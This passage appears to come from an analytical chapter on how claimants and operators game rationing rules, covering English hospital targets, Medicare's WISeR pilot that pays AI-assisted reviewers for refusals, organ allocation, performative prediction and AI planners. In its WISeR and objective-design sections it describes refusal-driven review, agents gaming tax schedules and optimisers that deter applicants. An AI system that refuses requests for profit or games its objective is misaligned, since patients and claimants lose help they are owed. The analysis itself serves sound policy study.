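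Making points expire would discourage hoarding, but it would also prevent sensible saving. If the scanner points expired every 100 days, a clinic would have 10 for each period. A clinic with an outbreak every two years could not save for it, and clinics with points left over would bid for scans they hardly needed just before the deadline. Interest-free loans of points, like those for small food banks, reduce the need for a reserve without penalising clinics that save.

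Claimants can also agree not to compete. Suppose two food banks would each bid 5,000 shares for a weekly load of pasta. If they take turns and the winner bids only 100, each gets half the loads and saves up to 4,900 shares every time it wins. They can then outbid the other food banks for cereal. Those food banks also get fewer shares back, because there are fewer spent shares to redistribute. A minimum bid limits the gain, and sealed bids from many food banks make the agreement harder to keep. As with the uniform rule, claimants can also gain by registering twice.

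The third problem is that bidding is difficult. A bidder who pays its own bid has to guess what others will offer. Someone who bids 60 when 20 would have won wastes 40, and someone who bids 15 gets nothing. Eric Budish and Judd Kessler studied an alternative with business students in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences (Accurately Enough)?* (2022). Students reported how much they valued each course. Software then gave them nearly equal budgets, found prices that left courses neither overfull nor needlessly empty, and bought each student the best timetable the budget allowed. Students preferred these timetables to the ones they got by bidding. But many made mistakes in reporting their preferences, especially about how much more they liked one course than another, which noticeably reduced the benefit.

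An AI assistant that writes applications can flood the allocator, but one that helps a claimant bid would not, because a claimant with 100 points has only 100 however many bids the software drafts. The assistant could not help someone who needs only one thing. Every patient on the waiting list for a heart would put all their points on it, so their bids would be equal and the allocator could not tell from them who was sickest.

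## How the people who run the ration respond

The staff and companies that apply a rationing rule also respond to incentives. A government may rate a hospital on its waiting times, or pay a review company out of the money its reviews save. Staff and companies can then improve their numbers without improving what the numbers are meant to measure, just as a family can lower its score by hiding a radio.

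### Targets in English hospitals

From 2001 the British government published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for every English hospital trust (a body that runs one or more hospitals), based largely on targets such as waiting times. Six of the twelve chief executives whose trusts got no stars in the first year lost their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood compared this regime with Soviet planning, and neither system used AI.

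Bevan and Hood describe three kinds of gaming from the Soviet record. The first is the ratchet effect, which Berliner found in the factories he studied. The second is the threshold effect, which arises because a pass mark gives no credit for exceeding it. The third is output distortion, or meeting the target by neglecting work that nobody measures.

Suppose hospitals must see 98 of every 100 emergency patients within four hours. A hospital that sees 96 of them after one hour and the other four after five hours fails, although its average wait is about 70 minutes. A hospital that keeps all 100 waiting for three hours and 55 minutes passes.

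The English targets did change reported performance. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. But some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, and those ambulances could not answer other calls. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and at some of them recorded arrivals clustered just under that limit.

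The worst harm came from output distortion. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which the target did not count, and 25 patients lost vision over two years. Falsification seems to have been less common. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three and reporting errors at 19.

Bevan and Hood point out that Soviet planning also succeeded at first. Gaming was hard to stop in both systems partly because the people at the top wanted good figures too, and a government that has promised shorter waits gains little by showing that its own figures are wrong.

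### A pilot that pays for refusals

Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approvals, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), ties operators' income directly to their decisions. Since January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed approval for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections in the spine. If a doctor treats the patient first, a technology company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it, so the clinic may not be paid.

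Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company earns money when it refuses a request and nothing when it approves one. To calculate the payment, CMS takes the average amount that Medicare has recently paid for the treatment in that state and reduces it by the share of such claims that Medicare was already refusing in 2025. The company gets 25% of the rest, multiplied by 100%, 95% or 90% depending on its quality score. If the average payment is $1,000 and Medicare was refusing 10% of claims, a refusal earns $225 with a top score and $202.50 with the lowest.

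CMS does not routinely update the 2025 refusal rate. If it did, a company that refused more requests one year would earn less for each refusal the next.

Companies also pay for their reviews. If a review costs 40, a company with a top score breaks even only when it refuses about 18% of requests. If doctors learned the criteria and stopped sending doubtful requests, as the pilot intends, the company would lose money.

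CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards against wrongful refusals:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- A company loses its payment if it approves the request on resubmission, or if the patient or clinic wins an appeal.
- Clinics can resubmit as often as they like, and the company gets only one payment per patient for each service.
- CMS audits decisions, and can withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot.

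Losing the payment deters wrong refusals less than it seems to. If the company approves a request that meets the criteria, it loses the 40 that the review cost. If it refuses and nobody objects, it gains 185. If it refuses and then approves the request on resubmission, it loses 80 on two reviews. Refusing therefore pays better than approving unless clinics get more than 85% of such refusals reversed. In Medicare Advantage, where few people appeal refusals but those who do often succeed, insurers reverse about 9% of all refusals. The share may be much higher in WISeR because resubmitting is easier than appealing, but CMS has not published it.

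When the company reverses a refusal on resubmission, it loses its payment for that refusal only if the clinic resubmitted within 120 days. If a discouraged patient returns after five months and a new request succeeds, the company keeps its payment for the original refusal.

The quality score does little to discourage wrongful refusals. A company with 1,000 sound refusals and a top score earns 225,000. If it also made 112 wrongful refusals that nobody contested and fell to the lowest score, it would earn 225,180. Only the threat of withheld payments or removal could outweigh that gain, and that threat depends on CMS noticing the wrongful refusals.

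Clinician review is the most important safeguard, because a clinician can disagree with both the software and the company's accountants. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions. It also questions whether reviewers have enough time and authority to overrule the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). Little is known about the software.

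The companies do have an incentive to exempt doctors who have submitted at least ten requests and had 90% or more approved, as CMS wants. At the invented prices, reviewing ten requests from such a doctor costs a company 400 and brings in at most 225.

### What the WISeR records show

In March 2026, EFF sued CMS for records of the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) made about 1,000 pages of them public in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) added more than 800 in October.

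CMS says companies should respond within 72 hours, but status reports from the first months describe many late answers, including one that took 83 days. In April, Senator Cantwell's office reported that the University of Washington's medical system was waiting 15 to 20 days for approvals that used to take one to three, and that almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who learned only at the clinic that he needed approval, and spent ten hours on the road to get one injection.

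The evidence on refusals is thinner. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. By comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 7.7% of requests in 2024. But WISeR covers only services that the government already suspected of overuse, and clinics new to the process probably left out documents, so we would expect even a company with no stake in the outcome to refuse a much larger share. Knowing how many decisions the companies later reversed would help show whether the refusals were justified. Healthcare Dive reports that members of Congress have asked for the number reversed after a doctor requested a clinical discussion.

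Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about their performance. Hanson summarises the letters and the companies' replies.

| Company and state | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None released |
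| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None released |

Most of these complaints suggest a rushed start more than a response to the payment formula. A company earns nothing from a request until it decides it, so a backlog that hurts patients also costs the company money. A month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, although approvals bring no income. Only the complaint about Virtix's refusals fits the theory that companies refuse requests to earn more, and the letter does not establish why Virtix refused so many.

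Paying for refusals can also cause problems when there is a time limit. If a test result is still missing when the 72 hours are nearly up, refusing the request meets the deadline and may earn 225, while asking the clinic for the result risks missing the deadline.

CMS maintains that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay and that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers. According to The Dispute Index, that statement predates the October records, so it does not address them. In its payment document, CMS also said it was reviewing feedback and would refine the pilot.

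The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, rejected the government's argument that the pilot left doctors' rights unchanged. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), GAO reasoned that the pilot moves decisions to companies that use a new method of review and earn money in a new way, either of which could change the outcome. It added that the actual effect on decisions was unclear. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot, which could run until the end of 2031.

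### Organs offered out of order

The regional organisations that place donor organs in the United States use a ranked list of patients that involves no AI, and they may skip patients on it to keep an organ from being wasted. In 2021 regulators began monitoring how many organs each organisation wastes, and the share of kidneys placed out of order rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023.

Anagnostides and colleagues attribute the rise to this monitoring. Calling a centre that is likely to accept can place an organ quickly, which reduces the risk of waste and the organisation's work. But the measure of wasted organs does not count the patient at the top of the list who never got an offer. Skipping patients also allows favouritism, because an organisation can choose centres it knows well. Organs placed out of order have gone disproportionately to more affluent patients.

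The number of discarded organs rose, but it should have fallen if skipping the order had mainly saved organs that would otherwise have been wasted. This evidence is not conclusive, because organisations under pressure to place more organs may also have begun collecting doubtful ones that they would once have left. Some of those would be discarded however quickly they were offered.

After federal officials began examining the practice in 2025, the share of all organs allocated out of order fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. Such a rapid change suggests that much of the skipping had been a choice. It could also mean that organisations now follow the list even when doing so risks wasting an organ, which would be threshold gaming of a new measure. Discard figures for the same months would help to distinguish the two explanations.

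### Ratings that discourage risky transplants

SRTR, the transplant registry, rates each transplant centre twice a year on a public five-tier scale, based on how many patients die on the waiting list, how quickly patients get a transplant, and how many transplanted organs still work after a year. A centre with a poor rating can lose its insurance contracts or its certification, so centres have a reason to protect their ratings.

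Suppose a centre transplants 50 hearts a year and 92% of the recipients survive the first year. Ten riskier hearts become available. Of the patients who would receive them, 80% would survive the year with a transplant and 60% would survive it if they kept waiting. Using all ten would save two lives but lower the centre's survival rate from 92% to 90%.

SRTR adjusts its ratings for risk, and a perfect adjustment would remove the penalty. Anagnostides and colleagues doubt that the actual adjustment is sufficient. The other two measures push the centre towards accepting organs, because patients who keep waiting may die on its list. But a centre can also protect those figures by not listing very sick patients, or by removing them when they deteriorate.

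About 20% of US heart candidates between 2010 and 2024 left the list for reasons other than a transplant or death. In more than a third of these cases, the centre had judged the patient too sick, and in nearly a third it recorded the reason only as "other". These figures show how many removals an outsider cannot check, but they do not measure gaming, because some patients are too sick to survive the operation.

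Centres may also put off risky operations until a new SRTR reporting period begins. The periods close in April and October, and centres accept more hearts and carry out more transplants in May. The increase is small but statistically significant. Anagnostides and colleagues found it after only one of the two deadlines, and they caution that it could have other causes.

### Paying reviewers without rewarding refusals

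Medicare could pay WISeR companies for reviewing requests instead of for refusing them. It already pays its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO. The table compares three ways of paying a company when a request meets the criteria, assuming each review costs 40.

| Payment rule | Company approves | Company refuses and nobody objects | Company refuses, then approves on resubmission |
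|---|---|---|---|
| 225 for each refusal that stands | −40 | +185 | −80 |
| 50 for every review | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| 50 once per patient and service | +10 | +10 | −30 |

Paying the company a fee for every review removes the large reward for refusing, but the company still does best by refusing first and approving later. With a single fee, a wrongful refusal carries a small risk and brings the company no gain.

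A company on a fixed fee, however, has no financial reason to look for waste. Refusing a worthless treatment earns it no more than approving it, and takes a clinician's time. This is a serious drawback, since GAO found in 2016 that less than 1% of Medicare claims were reviewed by hand, and CMS cites an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is waste.

CMS could respond by having independent clinicians recheck a random sample of decisions, without telling them what the company decided, and fining the company for both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Under the present formula, if one decision in 20 were rechecked, the fine for a wrongful refusal would have to reach 4,500 to offset the 225 the company gains when nobody objects. A single fee would remove that gain, so a much smaller fine would be enough.

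Medicare also pays some auditors a share of the overpayments they recover. These auditors review only claims that Medicare has already paid, so an auditor's mistake may cost a clinic money but does not delay treatment.

### Longer records and fixed triggers

Hospitals and transplant centres respond to ratings as well as payment. At a centre that does 20 transplants a year, one death lowers that year's survival rate by five percentage points. If the rate covers five years of transplants, one death lowers it by one point, so the centre has less reason to refuse a risky heart. Updating the record continuously would also remove the advantage of waiting until May.

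Anagnostides and colleagues also favour measuring how patients fare beyond the first year, because a transplant that fails after 18 months currently counts as a success. But regulators use short-term results because they need to spot a failing centre quickly. A centre that became dangerous this year might still look good in a five-year record, so regulators would need a separate alarm for sudden runs of deaths. The managers responsible may also have left by the time long-term results arrive.

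For organ offers, Anagnostides and colleagues recommend replacing the organisation's discretion to skip the list with a fixed trigger, such as a limit on the time an organ has spent outside the body, combined with other factors. Suppose each centre has a 5% chance of accepting a particular kidney, and there is time for 20 offers one after another. Making all 20 offers in list order places the kidney 64% of the time. If the organisation must instead offer it to 30 other centres at once after ten refusals, that rises to 87%. One of the first ten centres still gets the kidney 40% of the time, whereas an organisation free to skip at any point could ring a favoured centre straight away.

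Operators can game a trigger as well. An organisation that is slow to make its first offer will reach the time limit after fewer offers, so the rule should also require a minimum number of offers. Machine learning could set the trigger according to each organ's condition, which would save some organs that a fixed limit would reach too late, but whoever enters the organ's data could then influence the result.

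Discretion also has a legitimate use. Doctors may notice a danger that no formula captures, and Anagnostides and colleagues accept that some apparent gaming corrects for a crude rule. An allocator can allow this by letting operators depart from the trigger if they record a specific reason that an outsider can check, rather than just "other".

Bevan and Hood suggest making it harder for operators to predict exactly what the allocator will measure, and having independent inspectors check the figures that operators report. Managers at Bristol Eye Hospital knew that nobody would count follow-up appointments, so they could delay them without hurting the hospital's rating.

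## Writing the allocation objective

The English waiting-time targets rewarded hospitals for reaching a number without accounting for what managers would do to reach it. An AI system that designs a rationing rule can repeat this mistake on a larger scale, because it searches through far more rules for the one that scores best on the allocator's objective. The allocator may hope that a capable enough system would detect claimants' attempts to game it, so the wording of the objective would matter less.

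### Whether a stronger optimiser removes the problem

For a century, economists have debated a similar hope, that planners could replace markets. Hayek objected that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among many people. Daron Acemoglu asked in Project Syndicate in 2023 whether generative AI changes this, since it can absorb and interpret huge amounts of data. He rejected AI planning, arguing that a central authority would hold too much power and that much of what people know never enters any statistics. He also pointed out that Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s and used it to extract grain. Better data would not have helped, because the objective was the problem.

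Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, make a stronger case for central control. They model a headquarters and its local managers, as in a chain of cafés. AI turns what managers know from experience into data that headquarters can use, and it lets headquarters handle more branches at once. Central control is then sure to produce more than local control if

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

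Here N is the number of branches and K the number that headquarters can process. Coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager keeps when working without headquarters. With ten branches and an α of 0.5, λ must exceed 3.2 if headquarters can process five branches, but only 1.6 if it can process all ten.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list three forces that could still favour local control: limits to what machines can learn, delays in communication, and laws or preferences that keep people in charge. They do not list misreporting, and the managers in their model choose how much effort to invest but never lie about what they know.

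Lying matters less in retail than in rationing. Walmart's headquarters learns what customers want from records of what they have paid for. A shop that hands out free grain has no comparable record, because people may take it whether or not they need it. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) makes this problem central to its case against AI planning, and says the case would fail if someone found a way to reveal preferences without binding constraints. The points that American food banks bid with are not such a way, since they work only because each food bank has a limited number.

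*Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) argues that no amount of computing removes the reason to misreport. Fernández-Villaverde's example is the yearly timetable in his own economics department, where about 32 teachers submit their preferences and a couple of hours with a spreadsheet is enough to find the best assignment. But a teacher who would not much mind taking a large new course has no reason to admit it, because the extra work brings no extra pay. If the department instead paid teachers the prices they asked for, they would ask for more. They could also begin misleading colleagues about their tastes on the day they were hired. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) likewise counts getting people to report truthfully and the gaming of metrics among the serious problems of comprehensive AI planning.

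Fernández-Villaverde concedes that a truthful mechanism for the timetable may exist, but doubts that one would work for harder problems. The uniform rule is a truthful mechanism for simple problems, but it ignores which claimants would suffer most from going short. His other objection, that machine learning needs too much data, has weakened since 2020, as models have learned from workplace transcripts, sensors and digitised archives.

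In *Max*, the legal scholar Edward Parson (2020) imagines a planner with unlimited processing power that sends every firm exactly the right inputs. Managers can still cut quality or skim off supplies, because they know things about their firms that the planner does not. Parson is more hopeful about data that nobody has to report, such as equipment sensor readings and internal accounts, because it is harder to falsify. But he calls it a contestable assumption that such data, together with penalties, would keep the problem manageable. He prefers a planner that lets markets set prices and then adds a tax or subsidy to each sale. That design does not suit cases where goods are rationed because poor people cannot pay the market price.

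Simulations have not settled whether a computational planner allocates goods better than markets do. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two simulated markets in 15 artificial economies. The planner had the lowest loss in all 15, averaging about 0.10 against 0.27 for the better market. But about 41% of the sectors in a typical economy had no firm in the market version, and only the planner used the data on which industries supply which. The paper's test of honest reporting compared truthful reports with one pattern of exaggeration, under penalties that made exaggeration unprofitable. Fernández Salguero points out that other kinds of misreporting could still be profitable.

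Better observation would weaken some of the responses that claimants and operators have shown, but not all of them.

| Response | Effect of better observation |
|---|---|
| Hiding assets or copying a licence | Weakens it, because the allocator can compare the record with something the claimant does not control |
| Padding an order | Weakens it if the allocator can measure stocks and use |
| Hoarding | Reveals the reserves, but claimants still fear the next shortage |
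| Wasting energy to raise a baseline | Changes little, because Linde's power use was real |
| Holding back to avoid a higher target | Can strengthen it, because more of what people do affects their terms |
| Overspending in expectation of a rescue | Changes little once a hospital wing is half built and finishing it is the better choice |
| Gaming by operators | Weakens it only if somebody with authority wants to find it |

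A better optimiser can also help an allocator choose a rule that claimants have less reason to game, but only if the objective accounts for how claimants respond.

### A naive objective and a response-aware one

Let r be a rationing rule, D₀ the records from before its introduction, and D(r) the records that people and operators produce once it applies. V measures how much good the rule does on a given set of records, judged by claimants' true need. A naive objective chooses r to maximise

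V(r, D₀)

which assumes that claimants' data will stay as they are. A response-aware objective chooses r to maximise

V(r, D(r)) − κC(r)

where C(r) is what claimants spend in money, time and effort because of the rule, and κ is the weight that the allocator gives to those costs.

Suppose an agency has 100 million to distribute. Rule A gives 80% of the money to the neediest households on past data, but only 55% after people respond, because it relies on traits that are easy to hide. Rule B uses fewer traits and gives those households 70% on past data and 68% after people respond. Rule C adds a long interview to a more detailed test and gives them 74% on past data and 72% after people respond.

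| Rule | Placed with the neediest, past data | Placed with the neediest, after response | Claimants' costs | Score with κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 million | 55 million | 10 million | 45 |
| B | 70 million | 68 million | 2 million | 66 |
| C | 74 million | 72 million | 12 million | 60 |

The naive objective ranks the rules A, C, B from best to worst, and the response-aware objective reverses that order. The agency can reject rule A without a precise forecast of the response. If the other figures are right, A beats B only if more than 76 million of its 80 million still go to the neediest.

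Rule C scores higher than rule B if κ is below 0.4. An agency might accept a weight that low if the costs fell mainly on well-off people trying to cheat. But in the earlier example of the raised cut-off, genuine claimants had to spend half the value of the benefit on inflating their scores. A pound that a poor household spends on proving its need probably matters as much as a pound of aid.

### Rules that their own records confirm

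The idea of D(r) comes from research on performative prediction, which studies predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the idea to machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

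The theory distinguishes two kinds of good rule, stable and optimal. A stable rule is the best one for the records it produces, so retraining on those records leaves it unchanged. An optimal rule does best when the allocator judges each rule on the records that rule would produce. If nobody responds to the rule, the two are the same.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved that a stable rule can be the worst one available. Their algebra can be applied to a mobile clinic that opens d days a month and sees p patients each day. Suppose the month is worth dp − d², where d² is the cost of opening. People are more likely to come if the clinic opens often, so p = 1.5d.

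When the clinic opens four days a month, six patients come each day and the clinic is worth 24 − 16 = 8. From those records, the allocator calculates that three days would be worth 18 − 9 = 9, and cuts the clinic to three. Now only 4.5 patients come each day, and the clinic is worth 13.5 − 9 = 4.5. From the new records, the allocator calculates that 2.25 days would be best, and the cuts continue until the clinic is almost closed.

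Judged by the latest records, each cut looked like an improvement. Closing the clinic is a stable rule, because an empty clinic gives no reason to open it, but it is also the worst possible timetable. If the clinic had opened ten days a month, 15 patients would have come each day and it would have been worth 50. If instead p had been 0.8d, closing would have been the right choice, and the final records would have been the same. The allocator can distinguish the two cases only by varying the opening days.

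*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that ordinary learning algorithms also reach stability under wide conditions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there can be more than one stable rule. The starting point may therefore affect where retraining ends, and an allocator cannot conclude that a model is good because it has stopped changing. However, the 2020 paper includes a proof that stable rules lie close to the optimal one if the data respond weakly enough.

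Retraining can also correct a bad start. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that retraining moves towards the part of the outcome that the model does not influence, even when the model's influence is strong, provided that each new version is suitably shrunk or rescaled. Suppose a home-care agency divides 15 hours a week between two people in proportion to their scores. The first needs 10 hours and the second needs 5. Each score is the person's true need plus the hours they already receive, because carers who visit more often record more problems. If the agency starts by giving 5 hours to the first person and 10 to the second, both score 15 and each gets 7.5 hours. The next round gives them 8.75 and 6.25, and the hours keep moving towards 10 and 5.

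This works because both scores respond equally to the hours. If each hour adds two points to the second person's score and one to the first's, the first person's allotment settles at about 6.3 hours and the second's at about 8.7, so the second gets more care despite having half the need. Hardt also finds that when responses differ between cases, the settled predictions may no longer be proportional to the stable part. Real claimants do differ. In the Nairobi phone experiment, some people could game a formula more easily than others.

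An objective that rewards accurate prediction can also lead to bad outcomes. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, even when the predictions affect them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. If an agency predicts no claims from a district and closes its office there, the closure may stop people from claiming and so make the prediction accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting people's present behaviour, from steering, or pushing behaviour towards something easier to predict. An allocator should therefore define V by the help that reaches people in need.

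Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the data respond to a rule, then using that estimate to choose the best rule. The allocator could open the clinic on different numbers of days in different towns to learn the link between d and p before settling on a timetable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists some methods that search for the optimal rule directly and others that aim only for stability.

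### Simulated taxpayers

Some researchers test how simulated people respond to a rule before anyone uses it. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a small economy in which software agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Over ten simulated tax years, an AI planner sets the tax rates and shares the revenue equally among the agents. The agents and the planner both learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. The agents are rewarded for after-tax income and penalised for work, and the planner is rewarded according to whichever measure of social welfare the researchers choose.

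Training the agents and the planner together was unstable, because each kept changing the conditions the other had adapted to. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced taxes gradually and exposed the agents to many random tax schedules before the planner began to optimise.

They compared the planner's taxes with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates from the distribution of incomes and an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy with a single decision, the planner set nearly the same rates as the formula. In the full economy, the planner did better than the formula on both measures of welfare.

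| Measure of social welfare | Gain over the Saez formula, 4 agents | Gain over the Saez formula, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average well-being, with more weight on low earners | Over 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | Over 12% | 8.6% |

The first version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% gain in the trade-off between equality and productivity, and the later estimates are smaller.

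High earners learned to game the taxes by moving income between years. The planner's schedule taxed middle incomes more heavily than some higher ones, which rewarded uneven earnings. As an invented example, suppose income up to 40 is untaxed, income from 40 to 160 is taxed at 50%, and income above 160 is taxed at 10%. An agent who earns 150 in each of two years pays 110 in total, while one who earns 40 in the first year and 260 in the second pays 70. Zheng and colleagues did not find this gaming under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, where rates rise with income.

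The planner produced more welfare despite the gaming. A response-aware objective can allow some gaming if preventing it would lose more welfare than it gained.

The simulation also shows the danger of relying on past records. An ordinary regression on the agents' incomes and taxes estimated their elasticity (their response to tax) at 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with a value of about 3. Much of the difference came from trade. When taxes on the top earner rose, that agent bought less wood and stone, which reduced the income of the poorest agents even though their own tax rates had not changed.

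The experiment used few agents, and they could not hide income, so it tested one kind of gaming and no evasion. The agents also pursued their own interests more consistently than people do. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for real-world use. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues note in *Deep mechanism design* (2025) that the planner set marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, rates that voters would be unlikely to accept.

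### A fund shared among human players

Tacchetti and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also review experiments in which an AI system divided money among real people. In each round, four players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew before the system paid it back. One player received ten coins a round and the other three each received between two and ten. If the system divided the fund equally, players learned to contribute little and rely on what the others put in. If it paid people in proportion to their contributions, the gap between the player with the most coins and the others widened.

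Training the system directly on people would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers recorded people playing under existing rules and voting on which they preferred. They trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. The AI system searched for the rule that would get the most votes from these simulated players, and new groups of people then played under that rule and voted on it.

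The system's rule paid players according to the share of their own coins they contributed, so it treated someone who gave five coins out of ten the same as someone who gave one out of two. It paid little to anyone who gave less than about half. People preferred it to several rules the researchers had designed and to the decisions of human players who divided the fund.

Imitations may respond unrealistically to a rule that the original players never faced. A later method, HCMD-zero, reduces this problem by starting with a random rule, then repeatedly recording new people playing under the current rule, training new imitations and improving the rule. After about seven cycles, it produced a rule more popular than strong human designs.

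These experiments are a better test of how people react than a simulation with software agents, but the system already knew how many coins each player had. A benefits agency has to find out how poor its claimants are, which is the central difficulty of rationing. Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that such rules are not guaranteed to withstand strategic players. People who know that their behaviour will train the next version may try to influence it, as claimants do when an agency retrains on altered data. Votes are an incomplete measure of a good rule, because three players with few coins can always outvote the one with many.

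An allocator could combine these methods by giving simulated claimants every response in the table above, paying people to try to beat the rules that survive, and then running a randomised pilot. The Nairobi phone experiment came closest to the second step, because participants earned money by fooling the formula. A small pilot may miss a resale market that would develop only at full scale. Fernández-Villaverde makes a similar point about a café, which can learn how moving its soda stand affects sales, but not what would happen to prices and diets if every shop did the same. A short pilot would have missed Colombia's manipulation, which grew over several years.

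### Five choices in the specification

The allocation objective needs an estimate of each claimant's need, but requests are unreliable when supply is short because some claimants pad their orders or hoard. The allocator can give more weight to orders placed while stocks were plentiful, and can measure use in a random sample of claimants during a shortage. If the sampled factories use 50 tonnes for every 100 they order, the allocator can halve its estimate of total demand, but it should not halve every factory's order, because some will have ordered only what they need.

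**Which data the formula may use.** People may game the formula by hiding a trait, such as owning a radio, but the trait can stay in with the weight that works best after they respond. Past use needs stricter limits because of the ratchet effect, in which claimants who use less lose future support. The allocator can take data on past use from before the scheme began, or use a control group.

If the agency expects to spend 5 million of its 100 million budget on exceptions, it should optimise the rule for 95 million and keep the rest in a separate fixed fund. It can use the errors found in random checks to decide how much to reserve for correcting its own mistakes. The objective should penalise the rule for those mistakes even if nobody appeals.

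**What operators are paid for.** D(r) also depends on the people who apply the rule. If a company earns money for each refusal, its refusals reflect that payment as well as the claimants' need, and a model trained on them will learn both. The single fee and random rechecks suggested for WISeR would therefore make the records more reliable too.

A model that retrains on its own records can appear to improve while it gets worse, as happened at the clinic. The allocator therefore needs to check people chosen at random rather than by the model, including some it refused. Suppose the share of rule B's money that reaches the neediest falls from 68% to 63%. If all grants are the same size and inspectors check 100 of them, chance alone will typically move the measured share by 4.7 points, so the fall is easy to miss. With 1,000 checks, chance typically moves it by only 1.5 points. Checking recipients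 can show whether the current rule is getting worse, but the allocator has to try another rule to learn whether it would work better.

### Where the choices conflict

If the allocator leaves out past use to avoid a ratchet, a separate medical assessment could replace the lost information, but the assessment makes more work for the patient, which adds to C(r). Frequent retraining keeps up with real changes in need, but it also makes today's behaviour count against a claimant sooner.

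A fixed fund for exceptions can run out during an epidemic, and topping it up would lead claimants to expect the same again. The allocator could set the condition for extra money in advance, such as a rise in hospital admissions above a stated level, as long as the hospitals that would receive the money do not produce the figure.

Trials also take aid from some households. If the agency distributes 5% of a 100 million budget through a rule that turns out to give the neediest only 60% of the money instead of 68%, they lose 0.4 million. That is a small loss for learning how people respond, but the households that bear it did not choose to. Fernández-Villaverde raises ethical objections to experimenting on people, especially in health and education. Testing only rules that officials already consider about equally good weakens that objection, but it also makes the agency less likely to discover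 a very different rule that works better.

If the objective counts claimants' costs, an optimiser can reduce C(r) by making the process so discouraging that people never apply, since people who don't apply have no application costs. This may not show up in the share of aid that goes to the neediest, because the neediest households that still apply can receive larger payments. The objective therefore has to include a loss for eligible people who receive nothing. They do not appear in the agency's records, so the agency has to look for them through a separate household survey, and people may hide their assets from that survey too.

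The value of κ is a political judgement and cannot be computed. An official who prefers rule C to rule B can get rule C chosen by setting κ at 0.3, and the calculation will look neutral. The allocator should therefore publish κ and the reasons for its value before comparing the rules.
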